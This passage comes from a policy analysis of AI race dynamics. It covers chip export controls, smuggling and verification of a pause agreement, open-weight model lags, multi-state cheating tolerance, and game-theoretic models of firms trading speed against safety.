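Protecting model weights matters most, since theft could erase the lead at once. IFP cites a RAND estimate that a highly secure data centre for running models would cost $37 million to $50 million as a proof of concept and $277 million to $345 million at full scale. This is cheap compared with the billions the industry spends on chips, but researchers also need access to the weights while developing a model, and a secure building makes that harder.

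Knowledge is harder to control than chips. Egan notes that DeepSeek released its R1 model just over four months after OpenAI's o1, and that R1 performed about as well. DeepSeek may have trained on o1's outputs or picked up ideas from conversations at Silicon Valley parties. Secrecy could also conflict with an agreement such as Plan A, which requires research to be public.

### Chinese substitutes

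Chan thinks controls have slowed Chinese AI in the short run but may speed up Chinese chipmaking later. Chinese policymakers made self-sufficiency a priority after the United States cut off Huawei's foreign chip supply and later restricted AI chips. If they succeed, the controls will have given the United States a few more years of lead but a stronger competitor afterwards.

Anthropic replies that China was already spending heavily on chips before the controls. Chinese factories still cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, or make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. China's response to the H200, a good American chip, also suggests that it would keep trying to build its own chips if the controls ended. When Washington offered H200s, Beijing kept most of them out to protect its own industry. It may have done so because it expected Washington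 to cut off the supply again, in which case the earlier controls are still partly responsible for that decision.

For now the evidence supports Anthropic's view of the size of the lead, since Huawei's share of computing power is small and apparently falling. But an AI agreement also depends on knowing where the chips are. The American government can demand Nvidia's records of what it sold and to whom, but it has no such access to Huawei's records. The more China relies on its own chips, the more an American government would need Chinese cooperation to count them.

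### Chips that are harder to find

Smuggling also makes a later agreement harder to verify. A company that buys chips illegally has a reason to hide them from both governments, and may leave them out of any declaration. The 62,500 chips in the example based on the Supermicro case would fall within the 10,000 to 100,000 that Koopmanschap and Barten say a state might be able to hide. Controls could therefore reduce the number of chips in China while increasing the number that inspectors cannot find. If they cut China's stock from two million to 1.5 million but raised the untraceable share from 2 per cent to 5, the number of untraceable chips would grow from 40,000 to 75,000.

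Legal sales would not necessarily solve this. The New York Times visited the registered address of New Matrix, a Chinese company with a licence to buy H200s, and found an empty building, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. Corporate records linked the company's owners to a restricted investment firm. The licence created a record, but the American government could not determine from it who would use the chips.

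Better enforcement could help preserve the lead and also create records that an agreement could use for verification. IFP wants Congress to require AI chips to report their location, and wants BIS to keep a registry of who owns them. The November rule already makes suppliers ask foreign data centres about their customers. If a data centre refuses to answer, the supplier must assume it serves someone the rule restricts, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

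Stopping Chinese customers from renting chips abroad is more doubtful by this standard. A chip in Malaysia has a known owner, who can end a Chinese customer's access in a day, and it is in a country that foreign inspectors could probably enter more easily than China. If the new rule leads that customer to buy smuggled or Chinese chips instead, the United States may extend its lead somewhat but lose the ability to monitor what the customer is doing.

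### Whether Beijing would still sign

China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule. But China's account of Xi's meeting with Trump that week included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, said Beijing had good reason to preserve its relationship with Trump because it needed to stop further controls. The controls have not ended the talks, but nobody has yet asked China to accept limits or inspectors.

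Chip export controls could make a real agreement harder by making it more unequal. In Gan's game, raising the leader's expected share of control from 50 to 55 per cent lengthens the response window needed by 2 months, from 6.9 to 8.9. Halving the follower's growth adds only 1.3 months to its catch-up time at the start of a pause. If the controls also raised the leader's expected share by that much, they would at first do the agreement more harm than good, although they could still help later.

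Anthropic and IFP expect a large lead to give the United States more leverage. The United States could, for example, offer to relax the controls in return for inspections. In the simple model, releasing the equivalent of the 600,000 H200s would shorten the American lead by 1.4 months. If the inspections reduced the possible error in estimates of that lead from three months to one, American tolerance for undetected cheating would still rise by 0.6 months. Beijing has shown little interest in H200s, so it would probably ask for better chips or chipmaking equipment, and either could shorten the lead by more. Beijing would also have to trust Washington to keep the deal, and in the two years to December 2026 Washington announced worldwide caps and abandoned them, allowed the H200, and then restricted rented chips.

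## Tolerance when many states and firms compete

The argument so far has involved only one leader and one rival, but several states could build advanced AI, and companies do most of the development. A leader with several challengers has to apply the test G ≤ L − E − R to each of them, and the worst result determines how safe the leader is.

The rival that most threatens a leader's position may not be the closest one. Suppose one state is four months behind but could gain only one month in secret, while another is eight months behind and has enough hidden chips to gain six. The first could get within three months of the leader and the second within two. A leader that watched only its nearest rival would overestimate its remaining lead by a month.

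Challengers could also pool their chips. By the simple formula that converts a compute ratio into a lag, a state with a tenth of the leader's compute is about 12 months behind, while three such states together would be about six and a half months behind. The real gain would probably be smaller, because chips in three countries are harder to use for a single training run and the partners would have to trust each other with the resulting model.

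### A violation that only one state can tolerate

Suppose three states agree to pause when the second is four months behind the leader and the third is eight months behind. The second then secretly gains three months.

| | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's lead over the second state | 4 months | 1 month |
| Second state's lead over the third | 4 months | 7 months |
| Leader's lead over the third state | 8 months | 8 months |

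If the leader knows these gaps exactly and only wants to stay a month ahead, it can tolerate this violation. But the violation has also nearly doubled the second state's lead over the third. The third state might care more about the second than about the leader, perhaps because the two are neighbours with a border dispute. If the third state would rather have no agreement than be eight months behind its neighbour, one more month's gain by the second state would make it prefer no agreement.

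If the third state's limit were six months instead, it could tolerate a secret gain of only two months, while the leader could tolerate three. At the pace used earlier, a hidden programme gains half a month for every month it runs, so inspectors and governments would have four months to find the programme and respond before it exceeded what the third state could tolerate, and six before it exceeded what the leader could. An agreement that both states could accept would have to meet the four-month deadline, even though six months would be enough for the leader.

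The leader cannot ignore the difference. If the third state refused to sign because inspections were too weak, it would be free to develop AI openly, and the second state might then refuse to sign too.

### When small violations add up

A limit that keeps any one state's cheating harmless may still allow several states to do harm together. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that undetected chips can breach an agreement if their combined compute exceeds its threshold. For example, a state that hid 2,000 H100-equivalents and ran them at 40 per cent of maximum speed would need about 20 years to match the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Ten such states working together would need about two years, and each site would be well below the size that satellites reliably detect.

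To combine their gains, ten cheating followers would have to train a model together across ten countries. Nobody has done this at anything like that scale, and any one of the followers could give the others away. If they did not cooperate and each secretly gained one month, the leader's lead would shrink by one month, not ten.

Accidents are different, because each programme adds to the risk whether or not it shares anything. In the earlier example, a secret programme had an 11 per cent chance of causing an accident within a year. If the risks are independent, five such programmes have a 45 per cent chance of causing at least one accident in that time. A leader could therefore be unable to tolerate all five even if none of them could overtake it.

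More states will also be able to cheat as algorithms improve, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to become more expensive for this reason.

### How one cheater's gain reaches others

In the three-state example, the third state could steal the second's secret model. It would then be one month behind the leader instead of eight, without doing any research. The leader might not have planned for this, since the third state could never have gained seven months with its own chips. Stopping the second state's programme would no longer be enough, because the third would already have a copy of the model.

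A developer could also release the model's weights for anyone to download. A government running a secret programme would have little reason to do this, but a company that had broken the limit might release its model and pass it off as legal. Nobody can recall weights once they are public. AISI calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

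Open-weight models already limit how far behind a state can be. The latest estimate, from 3 December 2026, puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). In September, Mozilla estimated the lag at 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The lag seems to be longer in hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model scored about as well as the best closed ones had six to seven months earlier.

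These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If Raschka's estimate has the same bias, the lag is closer to six months than three.

A state also needs enough hardware to run the models it downloads. Mozilla's setup for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 AI chips, and according to its report, most of those who have this open model cannot run it. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of Mozilla's chart, a gap of more than four months. A treaty that limited unmonitored chips as strictly as MIRI's draft would stop most people from running the largest open models in secret, but it would hardly hinder a government that could hide a few hundred chips.

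oiip's *The Great AI Game*, from an Austrian foreign policy institute, considers this rapid copying the main reason second-tier states have access to the most advanced AI. For the three-state example, it means that the third state's eight-month lag is probably a measure of what it can build, since it could be using a model only three to six months old. The distinction matters because a state that can only download models will stop advancing when others stop releasing them.

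### States outside the agreement

A state that has not signed the agreement can use up a leader's margin without cheating. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead of a signatory. After allowing three months for error and keeping two in reserve, it can tolerate a secret gain of three months. A non-signatory starts ten months behind and keeps advancing at its usual pace while the signatories pause. After five months it is only five months behind, and the leader has no margin left against it (5 − 3 − 2 = 0).

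The outsider could also sell its models to the signatory. Unless the agreement prohibited this, the signatory would move from eight months behind the leader to five without breaking any rule. That would use up the three months the leader had set aside for undetected cheating by the signatory, so the leader would have to restart even if inspections worked perfectly.

Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the limits on anyone else, they estimate that the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. With a 24-month lead over outsiders and the same allowances, the leader's margin would last 19 months. It might last longer in practice, because an outsider would slow down as it ran out of things to copy.

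But an outsider can start from an open-weight model, and would then begin a few months behind. The estimate of a couple of years therefore depends on outsiders lacking the chips and researchers to improve the model. A company that disliked the limits could bring both by moving to a country that had not signed.

### Leads that belong to companies

The American lead that CAISI reports belongs to the companies that built the best American models. Other American developers may be behind the best Chinese developers. On Raschka's measure, Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier, nearly three months further back than the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon may have better models that it does not release.

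Suppose the two best American companies are level, the best Chinese company is four months behind them, and a third American company is six months behind them. The American lead is four months, but if a security breach or an accident forced both leading companies to stop, China would be two months ahead. A government that relies on such a lead has to consider how likely both companies are to be stopped, as well as how fast China could catch up.

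An agreement can also shrink the gaps between companies, depending on how it defines the limit. If every company stops at once, the gaps stay the same. If the agreement sets a ceiling at the level of the best existing models, companies below it can keep advancing until they reach it. In this example, all four companies would eventually be level, and the American lead would disappear without any cheating. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern in voluntary pacing, where the leader waits while its rival races to catch up.

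Once the companies are level, any of them could take the lead with a small secret advance. Inspectors would need to watch four companies closely instead of mainly one or two. A government that wanted to keep its lead would therefore prefer to stop everyone at once, but companies and countries that were behind would prefer a ceiling.

### Whether more competitors mean more risk

Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams usually makes a race more dangerous. Two papers from 2026 reach similar conclusions about AI companies but give conflicting explanations.

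*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed total of resources, they put more of that total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and the risk of catastrophe rises.

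When more than a certain number of firms compete, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Extra computing power always speeds up the race, but below the same threshold it can also make the race safer, because firms use part of it for safety. A chip limit could therefore increase the risk in a race between two or three firms.

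Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, lets each company keep its own compute however many rivals it has. The companies compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins them all. A company accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the danger by at least

**N × r + κ × (N − 1) × prize share**

N is the number of companies. The rate r, 0.25 per cent a month, measures how impatient they are, and κ, 7.5 per cent a month, measures how much a head start improves a company's chance of winning. The prize share is the part of the industry's total value that goes to the winner.

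The first term rises with N because each company counts only its own share of the danger. The second rises because each company has more rivals to take the prize from. With three companies and a prize share of a half, the required reduction is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month. If one authority set the same pace for all three, it would accept any delay that reduced the danger by at least 0.25 per cent a month.

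| | Share of compute spent on research | Months until AI surpasses human scientists | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies race | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four companies race | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Gan chose the inputs so that three companies would spend half their compute on research and face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The table therefore shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

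It also assumes that a race at a given speed is equally dangerous however many companies take part. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, a fourth company can make the others slow down. Here Gan disagrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, for whom fragmentation always shifts resources towards speed. Total risk still rises in Gan's examples, which go up to five companies, because a disaster can start in more places. Gan shows this numerically and does not claim that it holds in general.

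The better assumption depends on where the new competitor comes from. The model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues better fits a country that divides its chips among more companies, while Gan's better fits a new state that enters the race with its own chips.

The papers also differ on what happens if one company slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect its rivals to slow down too, provided they believe the commitment. In Gan's model, the rivals might speed up instead if the prize is small compared with what each company has at stake anyway. When one of the three companies adopts the common rule's pace on its own, the others cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent of compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction from a rule binding all three.

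A rule that binds only one country's companies could also let a foreign rival overtake them. When Gan adds the foreign follower from the agreement model, American companies that follow the common rule lose their lead after about 13.6 months. The slowest shared pace that would keep them ahead uses 0.85 per cent of compute for research. Gan estimates that the worldwide chance of catastrophe would be 72 per cent at that pace, compared with 80 per cent if everyone races. Most of the benefit of slowing American companies therefore depends on foreign rivals slowing down too.

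These results could make a state more tolerant of cheating. By Meyer's comparison, a state should tolerate more cheating when the alternative is worse, and an open race among four developers is worse than one between two. But more developers also means more potential cheaters. If each of ten parties had an independent 5 per cent chance of cheating undetected, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40 per cent.

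### Limiting chips together

Researchers have proposed several ways for a group of states to deal with these problems. One is to control the supply of chips to every state. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines they require, and three companies in South Korea and the United States make the fast memory. Neither Washington nor Beijing could control this whole supply chain alone, but a coalition that included the countries where these companies are based could.

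Such a coalition would not need to know in advance who might cheat. If it tracked every new chip, secret programmes would have to share the chips already missing. Koopmanschap and Barten say that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. If the number were one million, ten states could hide 100,000 each, but they could not each hide 200,000 unless they also diverted chips with known owners. The limit would also apply to outsiders, who could otherwise buy as many chips as they liked.

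Few of the detailed proposals go this far. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight, of which two include caps on chip production and only one, MIRI's draft, would restrict outsiders' access to rented computing power.

### Shared inspectors and a joint response

States could also share monitoring. The third state in the example might have no spy satellites and few agents, so it would depend on others to tell it what the second was doing. If three states each had an independent 20 per cent chance of discovering a hidden programme, the chance that at least one would discover it would be 49 per cent. The third state benefits only if the discoverer shares the evidence, and a leader that could tolerate the violation might prefer to withhold the evidence to protect its sources.

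A joint inspection body would reduce this dependence. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of rules for AI models in use, argues that a treaty limiting AI capabilities would need a shared authority to evaluate models, so that every member could check the others' claims. It also recommends digital signatures that members could verify across borders, once they had agreed whose signatures to accept.

The third proposal is for states to respond together. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would offer other states security and access to AI for permitted uses. The coalition would use export controls, sanctions and visa bans against states that refused to comply, and would disrupt their AI development if necessary. Collective action would give a small state a much stronger threat than restarting its own programme.

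Joint action can be slow. If three governments all had to agree and needed two, three and five months to decide, the response would take at least five months. Scher and colleagues try to avoid such delays by starting with an executive council of only the United States and China. In the three-state example, however, the state hurt most by the violation would have no vote on the response.

### Members with different margins

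Sharing the burden is hardest when members' margins differ. In Gan's two-country game, the country that is harder to deter sets how much monitoring the two need, and the country that gains less for its money sets how much they can afford. If all members pay for the same level of monitoring, adding members can make both conditions harder to meet but never easier.

For example, suppose three countries have the payoffs in Gan's main example, and the others would have 12 months to answer cheating by the first, nine months to answer cheating by the second and six to answer cheating by the third. Deterring them takes 0.032, 0.043 and 0.064 discoveries a month respectively. None considers a rate above 0.056 worthwhile, so an agreement among all three fails, although the first two could make one between themselves. The first two might save the three-way agreement by inspecting the third country more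 closely than they inspect each other, if it would accept that.

Unequal contributions could help in other cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agreement is worth 6 to the leader, 3 to the second state and 1 to the third, and that inspections strict enough to satisfy the third would cost 6. If each state paid 2, the third would refuse. If the leader paid 4, the second 1.5 and the third 0.5, all three would gain.

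But the leader has a wide margin, and inspections costing 2 might be enough for its own safety. If it paid for more, it would mostly be protecting the third state from the second. It might agree to pay if the agreement would collapse without the third state, but then the third state could exaggerate its fears to get others to pay. Nobody could easily check those fears, because the third state's tolerance depends partly on how much it minds being behind.

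A joint response faces the same difficulty. When the second state gains three months, the leader is still ahead and may not want to end the pause, or its trade with the second state, over a breach it can absorb. The third state could foresee this and refuse to rely on the leader's promise to respond. A coalition could agree in advance on automatic penalties, such as a halt to chip deliveries, that would begin before any member had to restart its own programme. But the leader would still have to carry them out when only another state's margin was in danger.
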